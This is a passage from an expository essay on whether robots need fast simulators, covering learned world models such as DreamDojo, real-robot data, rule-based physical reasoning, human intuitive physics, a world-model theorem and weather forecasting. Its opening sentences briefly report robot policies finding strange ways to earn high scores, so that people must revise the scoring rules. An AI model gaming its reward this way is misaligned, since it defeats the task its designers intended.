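Each training stage listed in the table took at most about half an hour, but getting policies working on all six robots took nearly eight weeks. Zakka and colleagues argue that training speed still matters, because people have to revise the scoring rules whenever the robot finds a strange way to earn a high score. Fifty revisions take a little over eight hours if each run lasts ten minutes, and about three weeks if each lasts ten hours. Once a run is down to ten minutes, though, most of the time left to save is in building the scene, choosing the scoring rules and working on the hardware.

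### Simulators that learn from video

A learned simulator could replace some of that labour with recordings. The largest attempt so far comes mainly from Nvidia, which sells graphics cards for both kinds of simulator and so profits from either. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. The difficulty with such video is that it shows the results of actions but has no record of the commands that caused them. The researchers dealt with this in four stages:

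1. One network looks at two successive frames and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers. A second network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers, so the numbers come to describe the movement.
2. A video generator learns to predict what follows from an image and a series of these movement codes.
3. The model trains further on recordings from a particular robot, with the robot's actual commands in place of the codes.
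4. The researchers train a faster version that needs four passes to turn random noise into images instead of 35.

On an H100, a graphics card for data centres, the last stage raised the speed from 2.72 to 10.81 frames per second. The robot videos had roughly ten frames per second, so the single-world speed rose from about a quarter of real time to about 1.1 times real time. The faster version's images matched the real recordings slightly less well over a one-minute prediction.

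In this step, DreamDojo's builders gave up a little realism for speed. They stopped at about real time because they wanted people to steer the simulated robot with a virtual-reality controller, which a person can't do at a hundred times normal speed. Nvidia's Jim Fan calls the approach "Simulation 2.0" because nobody has to write the equations or build the objects, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

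Gao and colleagues tested DreamDojo by having a two-armed robot pack fruit into a bag from 20 starting arrangements, using versions of a policy from different points in its training. They then ran the same versions inside the model. The real and simulated success rates rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.995. But the simulated rates were often higher, which the researchers attributed to the model's difficulty in producing subtle failures. It also simulates unusual actions poorly, such as slapping and fast waving. A team could therefore use it to choose the better of two fruit-packing policies, but not to estimate how often that policy will fail. The test covers one task and one type of policy, and people still had to watch and score the simulated attempts.

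*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers a much narrower domain. Its model, 3D World Simulator, converts camera images into a coarse three-dimensional grid, predicts how the grid's contents change after each robot command, and then fills in the detail. It runs the prediction network only once per step. Because it represents the scene in three dimensions, it can show the same moment from any camera and predict what touch sensors on the robot's fingertips would register.

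The model produces more than 50 frames a second on one RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. When simulating a single world, it runs at five times real time if each frame advances the scene by a tenth of a second, the interval in the demonstrations used to train its policies. It runs in real time if each frame advances the scene by a fiftieth of a second.

For each of six tasks, including folding cloth and threading rope, the researchers trained the model on about two hours of recordings from a real two-armed robot. The simulated space measures 52 by 32 by 28 centimetres, about the size of a large microwave oven. On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues warn that the cloth will look strange if a user pushes the arms into positions the training data doesn't cover.

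Within that space, the model is accurate enough to train robots in some skills. The researchers trained four types of policy on 100 demonstrations from the simulator and, separately, on 100 from the real robot. The two sets of policies had comparable average success on the real robot at folding cloth, pushing a block and fitting a plug into a socket. On the plug task, policies trained on simulated touch and images did much better than policies trained on real images alone.

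A larger version learned from 215 hours of recordings of 198 soft and everyday objects. Over 150-step rollouts, its predicted surfaces averaged 9.6 millimetres from the recorded ones for objects it had trained on and 12.1 millimetres for new objects. The extra 2.5 millimetres is a small loss of accuracy in return for not having to model each new towel or toy by hand, but errors of about a centimetre would still be too large for many jobs that need a precise grip.

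### Whether many copies can run cheaply

DreamDojo and 3D World Simulator simulate a single scene at close to real time or faster, but a physics engine's advantage comes from running thousands of scenes at once. The table compares how many seconds of experience each source can produce per second of real time.

| Source of experience | Hardware | Seconds of experience per second | What it needs first |
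|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine (Genesis, robot arms) | One RTX 5070 card | 111,000 | A hand-built scene |
| 3D World Simulator | One RTX 5090 card | 1 to 5 | Two hours of recordings per task |
| DreamDojo | One H100 card | 1.1 | 44,711 hours of video, plus robot recordings |
| Real robots, running without a break | 1,000 robots | 1,000 | The robots, and people to look after them |

The physics engine's figure is for arms without cameras, while the two learned simulators also produce images. The real difference in speed is therefore smaller than in the table, but still very large. Matching the engine's output would take about 100,000 H100s running copies of DreamDojo, or at least 22,000 gaming cards running copies of 3D World Simulator.

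Running several copies on each card may reduce those numbers, but probably not by much for DreamDojo, because generating detailed images with a two-billion-parameter network already uses much of the card's capacity, unlike simulating a single arm.

Gao and colleagues run a small batch of simulations when they plan with DreamDojo. Five versions of a policy each propose an action, the model predicts all five results together, and another network picks the best. This nearly doubled the robot's success compared with choosing a proposal at random, so even five slow simulations can be useful.

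The 256 H100s that trained the original model could run 256 copies of the faster version, simulating a combined 277 or so hours of experience per hour. At that rate, the 10,000 years of driving practice behind Gigaflow's policy would take 36 years. Testing a policy takes far less time. The 20 fruit-packing attempts lasted about 80 seconds each, so one H100 could simulate them all in about 25 minutes, and 20 could do it in just over a minute. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an hour of simulated experience costs a little under $3, which is much more than it costs with a physics engine but probably much less than an hour with a real robot and its operator.

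A simulator that learns physics from data can still be fast. The world model in SuperMimic ran more than ten times as fast as the physics engine it learned from, because it predicted only the state of one robot's body. DreamDojo is slow because it draws a whole scene and has to handle thousands of kinds of objects. It trades aggregate speed for breadth and realism, which is sensible for testing policies and comparing a few actions, but it is still too slow for trial-and-error learning on Gigaflow's scale.

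### The case for real robots

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robots mainly on real data, doubts that simulation can come first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why robots don't learn from simulators as well as pilots do. Levine replied that a pilot uses a simulator to get better at flying a real plane and knows that a test will follow. He said a model trained on simulated and real data together has no such goal built into its training, and learns the simulator as just another task. He compared this to someone who plays a flying game for its own sake and later finds himself in a real cockpit.

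His remedy is to start with real data. He argues that language models can make good use of synthetic text because they have already learned from a great deal of real text, and he expects robots to follow the same path. He also sees a limit in principle, because experience that a system invents for itself lets it rehearse and consider alternatives but "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world".

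Simulation cannot supply facts that nobody has measured, such as how slippery a particular counter is, but it can help a machine learn skills. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet programs still needed millions of games against themselves to learn to play well. Gigaflow's policy likewise learned to drive from simulated physics, maps and scoring rules that people had written. When the rules of a task are known well enough, most of the work of learning it can be computing their consequences. The rules are less well known for cooking an egg than for driving on a dry road.

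Levine makes a related argument in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. According to readers' comments, the essay argues that simulations, human videos and hand-held grippers can supplement robot data but not replace it. A more capable model is better at telling these surrogates from the real thing, so it carries over less from one to the other. Hiding the difference would only weaken the model. One commenter objects that a tennis player can learn most of the game from drills before moving on to strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real play is needed. Another suspects that simulators may improve faster than models' ability to tell them from reality.

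The policies of Zakka and colleagues are closer to the tennis player, since they learned entirely from simulated drills and then worked on real robots. But each policy did only one narrow job. Levine is talking about one model that does many jobs, and there is much less evidence that simulation alone is enough for that.

Robots at Levine's company provide some evidence for his side. One of them, while folding laundry, accidentally took two T-shirts from the bin and threw the second one back so that it could fold the first. When staff dropped other things on the table, it put those away too. Levine says nobody had set out to collect data for this, and he thinks the robot was combining pieces of behaviour from different recordings. These are anecdotes from a founder, though, and in the independent comparison described earlier, the company's π0.5 policy coped much better with unfamiliar places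 than with unfamiliar jobs.

Real data is also scarce. Levine estimated that his company's collection was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. He doesn't know how much data would be enough. He would rather ask how much it takes to make robots useful enough to put to work, because they would then collect more data as they worked.

A fleet of a thousand robots collects 1,000 seconds of experience per second, or 24,000 hours a day if the robots never stop. If people have to steer them, each robot yields only three usable hours a day, according to an estimate in Fan's 2026 talk, and the fleet collects 3,000 hours. It would then take about 15 days to match DreamDojo's 44,711 hours of video. Gigaflow's 10,000 years of practice would take the fleet ten years without a break, or 80 years at three hours a day.

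A fleet of robots is a poor way to collect data in bulk, but a good way to discover what a simulator lacks. Suppose one omelette in 100,000 goes wrong in a way nobody has thought of, and each omelette takes ten minutes. A single robot cooking day and night would encounter the problem about once every two years, and a thousand robots about every 17 hours. The problem would never occur in a simulator unless its equations or training data already contained the cause.

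These figures leave out the difficulties of working with real robots. According to The Decoder, Fan lists time, wear, safety and the work of resetting the scene as the limits on real-world learning, and World Labs gives a similar list. Fan's employer and World Labs would both gain if robot makers moved their training into simulation, but Levine, whose company faces these difficulties itself, also compares building such robots to the Apollo programme.

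### What the recordings leave out

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the real-world data usually used to train robots is also incomplete. Tesla and Figure, which build humanoid robots, had announced that they would teach manual skills largely from video of people at work. Brooks objects that video shows how hands move but not the forces they apply or what they feel. Steering a robot remotely is only a little better, since the operator gets almost no sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses that robots trained this way are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

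Brooks adds that learning from raw data succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had first worked out how to present sound and pictures to the learning program. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do most manual work as well as people within decades. He forecasts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. *Scientific American* contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in March 2025 called it "a few-years-away problem". Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, and Huang has at least as much to gain from his own forecast.

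If Brooks is right about touch, the shortage of touch data affects both learned simulators and robot fleets. A million hours of video would not show how hard to grip an egg, and a fleet without touch sensors would not collect that information either. The plug experiment by Wang and colleagues supports his view that touch matters, but it also suggests that the shortage can be overcome. Their robot had fingertip touch sensors, and about two hours of recordings were enough for the simulator to produce useful touch data for that one task.

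### Simulation that starts from real data

World Labs claims to have gone further than any of these projects. It says that its policies learn complex handling tasks with no real-world training data and then run for hours on physical robots, and that its simulations predict which policies will do better and where they will fail. The company calls this the first time that policies trained wholly in simulation have transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks, although Zakka and colleagues had already transferred such policies to six robots for simpler tasks. These claims are the company's own, published a week after it bought the business that developed the technology. They are also not independent of 3D World Simulator, because Yunzhu Li, that project's last-named author, joined World Labs' Fei-Fei Li to discuss the purchase.

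The phrase "zero real-world training data" describes only the policy, since the simulator itself starts from recordings of the real scene and demonstrations of the task. Levine made a related point in his interview with Patel, where he said that the best source of synthetic experience is probably a very good learned model, and that such a model gets its knowledge from the world.

The important measure in practice is how much useful training a team gets from each hour of real recording. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the simulator for each task learned from about 200 real episodes, while the policies trained on real data needed only 100 demonstrations. A team that wanted a single policy for one of these tasks would have used less robot time without the simulator.

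The simulator saves work when the team reuses it. It can produce images from a new camera position without anyone repeating the demonstrations, and it can test dozens of later policies from the same starting positions without wearing out a robot. Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real success from 20 starting positions per task and found a strong correlation, as Gao and colleagues had with fruit. A team can therefore discard most bad policies in simulation and test only the remaining few on the real robot, which it still has to do to find out how often they fail.

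## Acting well without a detailed simulation

A robot cook reaches across a table for the salt, and its elbow is about to pass close to a glass near the edge. A wider path would take four seconds longer. The short path has a 5% chance of knocking the glass off, and clearing up a broken glass takes ten minutes. If p is the chance that a falling glass breaks, the short path adds an expected 0.05 × p × 600 = 30p seconds of cleaning, so the wider path is better whenever p is above about 13%.

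The robot therefore needs to know only roughly how likely a falling glass is to break, because it would make the same choice at 30% as at 90%. A detailed simulation could supply that estimate, but it would have to follow the glass as it tips, tumbles and hits the tiles. It would then have to follow the cracks, which can travel at about 1,500 metres per second and cross a tumbler in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

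The argument's first premise is that acting well requires knowing the results of many untried actions. This can be true even if simulation is unnecessary, because a robot can know that a push will probably break a glass without computing the steps in between.

### Rules in place of rollouts

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus have argued for years that AI researchers expect too much of simulation. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* describes twelve kinds of difficulty with simulation. In one of their examples, someone puts several objects in a box, closes the lid and shakes it hard. A simulator has to compute every collision, which takes more work as the objects increase in number and complexity, whereas a person just applies the rule that things in a closed container stay there.

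Rules also work when there is too little information to start a simulation. People don't need to know how eels swim to tell that one will stay in a closed fish tank, or what two suitcases weigh to tell that the heavier one will be harder to lift. The rule that thin glasses usually break when they fall from a table onto tiles would be enough for the robot cook, which could learn it from a few videos or a sentence of text.

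The rule that a dropped glass breaks can be wrong, for example if the glass lands on a rug. Davis and Marcus accept that simulation works well for predictions when the information is complete, the theory is good and the scales of time and distance are moderate. They argue from examples, which can't establish how much of physical reasoning could be done with rules. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) concede in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* that this share is difficult or impossible to quantify at present.

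### Models that keep only what the decision needs

A program can also simplify the model itself. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a model can leave things out at no cost to the decision. Many learning programs keep an estimate, v, of how good each situation is, and improve it by looking one step ahead:

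new value of s = average of [r + γv(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the one that follows, r is the reward for the step, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The average covers the actions the policy might choose and their possible results. Two models are *value equivalent* if they produce the same new values for every policy and every estimate v in a chosen set.

Suppose the robot cook values a whole glass at 0 and a broken one at −600, because sweeping up the shards takes ten minutes (600 seconds). A detailed model of the fall might distinguish a million arrangements of shards. A crude model has two outcomes, broken with a probability of 80% and whole with a probability of 20%. If the detailed model also gives an 80% chance of breaking, both models give the fall an expected value of −480 (with γ set to 1 and no other rewards), so the robot loses nothing by using the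 crude one.

The two models stop being equivalent once it matters where the shards are. If a child is about to walk in barefoot, shards by the door are much worse than shards under the table, and the crude model doesn't distinguish them. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value estimates to the set can only reduce the number of equivalent models, until only a perfect description of the environment is left.

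They also calculated how quickly the freedom to simplify a model shrinks as it has to be right for more policies and value estimates. In a world with ten situations and three actions, a full model contains 270 independent probabilities, nine for each of the 30 pairs of situation and action. If the model has to be right for three sufficiently different policies and four sufficiently different value estimates, at most 180 of those 270 dimensions remain free. With ten such value estimates instead of four, none remain free. A robot with a single job can therefore use a much simpler model than a robot that might have to do anything.

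Grimm and colleagues see the same principle behind MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. MuZero plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and its training doesn't require the model to reproduce the board.

Leaving things out can even improve a model that is too small to capture everything. Developers usually train a model to make the observed results as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that the usual training takes no account of what the model is for, so the model may represent irrelevant things. In the kitchen, it might predict the tile pattern very well but the chance of breakage badly.

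### Models that predict in an internal code

MuZero's training depends on a score, such as winning the game. For a robot that has to do many jobs, developers may not know in advance which scores will matter. They can instead train it to compress each camera image into an internal code, a much shorter list of numbers, and to predict the next code. LeCun calls his version of this idea a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which is where the "JEPA" in V-JEPA 2 and Fast-JEPA comes from. In outline, the training works as follows:

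1. An encoder turns the current image into a code.
2. A predictor uses that code and the robot's action to predict the next code.
3. The encoder turns the real next image into a code as well.
4. The training program adjusts the networks to bring the predicted code closer to the real one.

A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains 196,608 numbers. To draw the floor after the glass has fallen, a video generator has to place every shard and reflection, although nobody could predict their positions. A code can record only that the glass is broken. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts codes instead of images, which is much of the reason it chose its actions so much faster than the video generator in the earlier comparison.

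An encoder that gave every image the same code would make the codes perfectly predictable but useless. Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, avoids this by also learning to reconstruct the image from the code. Its policy then trains on codes the model predicts, much as SuperMimic's policy trained on predicted robot states.

A code may also leave out something important, such as a hairline crack in a glass, which barely changes the image but makes the glass much more likely to break. Training like MuZero's would tend to keep the crack in the code if it affected the score, but training on images alone might not.

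### Models that jump ahead in time

A glass takes 0.39 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high. A physics engine with one-millisecond steps computes about 390 states for the fall, but the formula √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height, gives the impact speed of 3.8 metres per second directly.

Engineers can't get the same saving by lengthening the steps. In an example from Davis and Marcus, a compact disc falls flat onto another from a height of one metre. If the steps are longer than a third of a millisecond, the falling disc can be above the other at one step and below it at the next, so the simulator misses the collision. The fall therefore needs more than 1,300 steps, nearly all of them before the discs touch.

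A program can instead calculate when the next collision will happen and jump to it. Davis and colleagues suggest simulating a bouncing ball by going from one bounce to the next, checking only whether the path crosses a target. But finding the time of the next collision can be extremely hard. For rotating rigid objects, such as a tumbling glass, nobody knows whether a method exists that always works.

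Davis and Marcus give the extreme example of a person who closes their eyes and stops seeing Polaris, a star 433 light years away. A simulator with steps short enough to register a photon hitting an eyelid would need more than 10²⁰ steps to follow the photon from the star, and in almost all of them the photon would only move a little further. The sensible method is to represent only the few moments when something happens, but then most of the reasoning goes into choosing those moments, and little of it is simulation.

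A learned model can also skip the steps in between, as Fast-JEPA did, but then it gives no information about those steps. If the model jumps from the push to the broken glass on the floor, the robot can't use the prediction to find when it could still have caught the glass.

### What people do

People handle glasses well, so it matters whether they run anything like a physics engine in their heads. In 2013 the cognitive scientists Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that they do, and called it an "intuitive physics engine". Davis and colleagues describe two of the experiments Battaglia and his colleagues ran. In one, people looked at a tower of blocks and judged whether it would fall and, if so, which way. In the other, people saw towers of red and green blocks on a table and judged whether hitting the table would knock off more red or more green blocks.

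Battaglia and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a program that shifted the blocks by small random amounts to imitate imperfect eyesight, then ran a physics engine on each version of the tower. If 14 of 20 versions fell, the program gave the tower a 70% chance of falling. People's answers were consistent with the program's.

Other experiments suggest that people can simulate but often take a shortcut. Daniel Schwartz and John Black showed people two gears of different sizes with a mark on each, and asked whether the marks would meet when the gears turned. People could answer by picturing the gears turning or by comparing the distances along their rims. The researchers expected picturing to take longer the further the gears had to turn, and comparing to take about the same time for any angle. The results largely matched these predictions. Mental simulation therefore seems to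 take time in proportion to the motion it covers, and a good rule saves that time.

A similar pattern appeared when people watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed whether it would reach a red or a green target first. Their guesses mostly matched those of a noisy simulation. But when the table's layout allowed the ball to reach only one target first, people answered much sooner than the simulation predicted.

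Simulation sometimes beats the rule people would otherwise use. Schwartz asked which of two equally tall glasses, one narrow and one wide, has to tilt further before it pours, if the water stands at the same height in both. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. (The narrow one has to tilt further.)

Davis and colleagues argue that people make too many errors that a simulation would not make for simulation to be their main method of predicting physical events. If someone cuts the string of a swinging pendulum, people are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch the weight, but when asked to draw its path, they often get even the general shape wrong. If people used the same mental simulation for both tasks, it should produce the same path. In experiments by Davis and colleagues, people had trouble keeping track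 of ten objects and often failed to notice when one or two appeared or disappeared.

People also sometimes judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Counting simulated results can't produce this error, since every run in which both events happen also counts as a run for each event.

These critics find it plausible that for some tasks people rely on learned perception instead, learning to see that a tower is unstable much as they learn to recognise a cat. Cooks, for instance, know how an egg sets from watching eggs set, and hardly any of them know the chemistry. But Davis and colleagues admit that such knowledge is hard to combine. Someone who has learned separately about falling towers and spilling coffee still has to put the two together when a full cup stands on an unstable tower. A physics engine that includes both blocks and liquids does this automatically.

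Psychologists have not settled whether people rely on simulation to act. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes simulation as the dominant theory, but cites recent experiments in which people relied on a quick, good-enough and rather inflexible link between what they saw and what they did.

### One imagined ball at a time

If people do simulate, they seem to simulate very little at once. The psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman tested this limit in nine experiments with 313 people (*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, 2025). Participants watched an animated ball bounce until it vanished, imagined the rest of its motion, and indicated when it would hit the ground. With one ball, their estimates agreed with the true times.

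With two balls, the estimates changed substantially. Balaban and Ullman compared these estimates with two computer models, one that moved both balls at the same time and one that moved them one at a time. The one-at-a-time model fit better. Difficulty in responding to two events did not cause this one-ball limit, and strong cues that the balls belonged together reduced it but did not remove it.

Ullman himself favours the theory that the brain runs simulations much as a video game does. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), he and Balaban had expected a limit of three or four objects. Offering participants money for correct answers made no apparent difference. People did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed. That fits older research on visual tracking, which found that people can follow about three to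 five moving objects, according to *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*.

Objects that break may be even harder to simulate. *Illusions of Imagery and Magical Experiences* cites the success of certain magic tricks to suggest that people may be worse at imagining objects changing shape than rigid objects moving. If so, a person who moves a glass away from the edge of a table probably hasn't worked out how it would crack.

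A single graphics card can simulate more than 100,000 robot arms at once, while a person may be able to imagine only one moving ball at a time. Yet people are still much better than robots in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison is limited because these experiments test deliberate imagination, and the parts of the brain that control movement may make many predictions without a person noticing. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that skilled action depends on consciously simulating many detailed futures.

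### How much practice people and machines need

People also learn physical skills in real time. A child learns to carry a full glass by trying it and sometimes spilling. Whatever happens inside the child's brain, no outside simulator speeds up the practice, so human-level skill can't require one.

One reply is that people, unlike many machines, don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped human bodies and brains, and an adult learning to drive has already spent a childhood learning how objects move. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18. Gigaflow's policy learned from about 10,000 years (88 million hours) of simulated driving, more than 800 times as much. In LeCun's 2019 Atari comparison, the program needed about 330 times as much play as a person did. A machine that learns this inefficiently may need fast simulation even though people don't.

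It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from evolution. Davis and colleagues point out that there were no wheels during the main period of human evolution, so people probably did not inherit detailed knowledge of how bicycles move, yet most can learn to ride one. People may inherit less a store of physical facts than an efficient way of learning, and engineers could in principle build something similar.

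The reply therefore supports the narrower claim that today's learning algorithms need a lot of practice. If algorithms keep improving as SuperMimic improved on PPO, they will need less of it, and simulated practice will become less important.

Machines can also get experience in ways that children can't. The 44,711 hours of video used to train DreamDojo equal nearly eight years of waking life at 16 hours a day. A thousand robots working nonstop would collect 105,000 hours of experience in less than five days. Neither is equivalent to a childhood, because video leaves out some of what a child experiences and practising in parallel has limits. But both undermine the claim that a machine needing more experience than a person must get it from a simulator.

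### A proof that general agents contain a model

The human evidence leaves open whether an agent could do without a model altogether. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so that an agent can simply keep looking and reacting. According to the theorem described earlier, from *General agents contain world models*, even an agent that works this way must contain a model if it is general enough. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this under the following assumptions:

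- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The chances of each result stay the same over time.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

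The third assumption fails in a kitchen where a broken glass cannot be replaced, but it would hold if the robot had an endless supply of new glasses.

To see how precisely the robot's choices reveal its model, suppose an observer offers it two tasks, and its first action shows which one it has chosen. Both involve pushing ten glasses off the table, one after another. The first task succeeds if at most k glasses break, and the second succeeds if more than k break. If each glass has an 80% chance of breaking, the second task is easier when k is small. At k = 7, the chance that more than seven break is 68%. At k = 8, the chance that at most eight break is 62%, so a good robot switches to the first task. An observer who sees the switch at eight out of ten can infer that the robot's choices reflect a chance of about 80% that each glass breaks.

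Longer goals give a more precise estimate. If p is the true chance of a result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When p is 80% and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within six percentage points of the truth for goals of 101 subgoals, and within two for goals of 1,001. If δ rises to 0.5 with 101 subgoals, the error is still at most eight points, so success on long goals matters more than a low failure rate.

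The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a true probability of one in 1,000, the same calculation with 101 subgoals and a δ of 0.1 allows an error of about half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that the event can happen. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different results.

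They also tested agents that broke one of the assumptions. In a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half.

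Both the theorem and the result on value equivalence imply that the wider the range of tasks, the less a model can be simplified. Under either result, if the robot's goals and later outcomes depend only on whether a glass is whole or broken, a model with those two states is enough and can omit the cracks.

The theorem does not show that needing a model means needing a fast simulator, because its formula does not include computing time. The number n counts subgoals, and a single step could last a millisecond or several hours. The observer, who reconstructs the model, can take as long as necessary. The theorem would still hold if the robot had looked up every action in a huge table.

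Richens and colleagues do see a different limit on speed. They conclude that an agent that can't learn an accurate model in advance will have to do some of its learning on the job, and can do so only as fast as it can interact with the world. A robot learning to handle ordinary glasses may break a few. The delay is much more serious when each result takes months to arrive and nobody can predict it beforehand.

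## Physical processes that resist being computed in advance

Some physical outcomes are hard to predict only because nobody has built a good enough model yet, but others may stay unpredictable however capable the predictor is and however fast its computer. Physicists and computer scientists have proved several such limits on prediction, and some writers take them as evidence that simulation will constrain machine intelligence.

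### Chaos

Suppose a robot is shaking a pan of peas and has to predict where one particular pea will be. The peas keep knocking into one another, and each collision magnifies any error in the robot's estimate. In a *chaotic* process like this, a small error grows roughly exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. The prediction stays useful until the error reaches the largest one the robot can tolerate:

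usable horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

If λ is 5 per second, the camera is accurate to 0.1 millimetres and the robot can tolerate an error of one centimetre, the horizon is 0.92 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or 1.4 seconds.

A faster computer delivers the prediction sooner but does not extend the horizon. At ten times real time, computing 0.92 seconds of motion takes 0.09 seconds and leaves the robot 0.83 seconds to act. An infinitely fast computer would leave 0.92 seconds. Once a simulator computes the peas' motion comfortably faster than real time, a better camera helps the robot more than a faster computer does.

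The robot could instead use a fast computer to simulate the pea from many slightly different starting positions and count how often it ends up in each part of the pan. This would give useful probabilities for the first second or two. After that, the pea could be almost anywhere, and the simulations would no longer help predict where.

### Weather forecasts have to outrun the weather

A weather forecast has to arrive before the weather it predicts, so forecasters need a simulator that runs faster than real time, and they have had one for decades. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs such a model up to 15 days ahead, in an *ensemble* of 51 versions that start from slightly different conditions. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026)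 reports that global forecasts come out roughly seven hours after the time they start from. Even if the computing took all seven hours, a 15-day forecast would run at about 51 times real time.

Models trained on past weather are even faster. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one A100 graphics card, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). That is a single-world speed of nearly 5,800 times real time, partly because the model advances the atmosphere six hours at a time. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the ensemble version runs ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

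The extra speed adds little warning time. At 51 times real time, a ten-day forecast takes less than five hours, so an instant forecast would arrive less than five hours earlier. Forecasts that need little computation are valuable mainly because forecasters can run more of them.

The learned models are often more accurate too, but not always. The table compares three of them with physics-based models. The storm figures come from a preliminary analysis by the climate scientist Brian McNoldy, which Jacobs (2025) describes in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*.

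| Learned model | Physics-based model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3 (Google) | ECMWF ensemble | Temperature at weather stations not used in training, 2024 | Error up to 40% lower at short range |
| AIFS ensemble, first version | ECMWF ensemble | Wind at 9,246 stations, July to November 2025 | Physics-based model substantially better at every range |
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model | US Global Forecast System | Position of Atlantic storms five days ahead, 2025 | Average error of 165 nautical miles, against 360 |

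In the first row, Google's researchers tested their own model. In the second row, the gap shrank greatly after Kocsis and Baran corrected both sets of forecasts for systematic errors. ECMWF has since released a new version of the AIFS ensemble. The storm comparison leaves out ECMWF's physics-based model, which has historically done about as well as the official US hurricane forecasts or slightly better.

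Chaos makes progress in forecasting slow, because even a large cut in error extends a forecast only slightly. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's errors in the upper atmosphere are roughly 5% lower than its predecessor's, which lets it forecast about six hours further ahead at the same quality. That improvement took a little over a year, whereas forecasts have traditionally improved by about one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year.

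### The two-week limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements can extend a weather forecast only up to a finite limit, although the horizon formula suggests they could extend it without end. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each refinement of the measurements adds less time than the one before. If the first refinement added four days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total would never exceed eight days. Forecasters usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

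*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit. The study used GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would make forecasts of past weather match what happened. With the best changes, the forecasts remained skilful for at least 33 days. The same starting conditions also improved forecasts in a second learned model, but by less, so some of the changes were probably compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search relied on knowing the later weather. The experiment still suggests that much of the two-week limit comes from not knowing the present state of the atmosphere well enough.

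Forecasters can still make useful predictions about later weeks if they predict less detail. They can estimate the chance that the fourth week will be warmer than usual without predicting which day it will rain. ECMWF's physics-based system forecasts up to 46 days ahead, and ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces an experimental learned model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### Record-breaking weather

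A model that learns from past weather might fail when conditions are unlike any it was trained on. GeekWeek's *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań*, a Polish news report, describes a test of this by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in *Science Advances* (2026). On record-breaking events from 2018 to 2020, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model was more accurate than the learned models, which underestimated temperatures during heatwaves.

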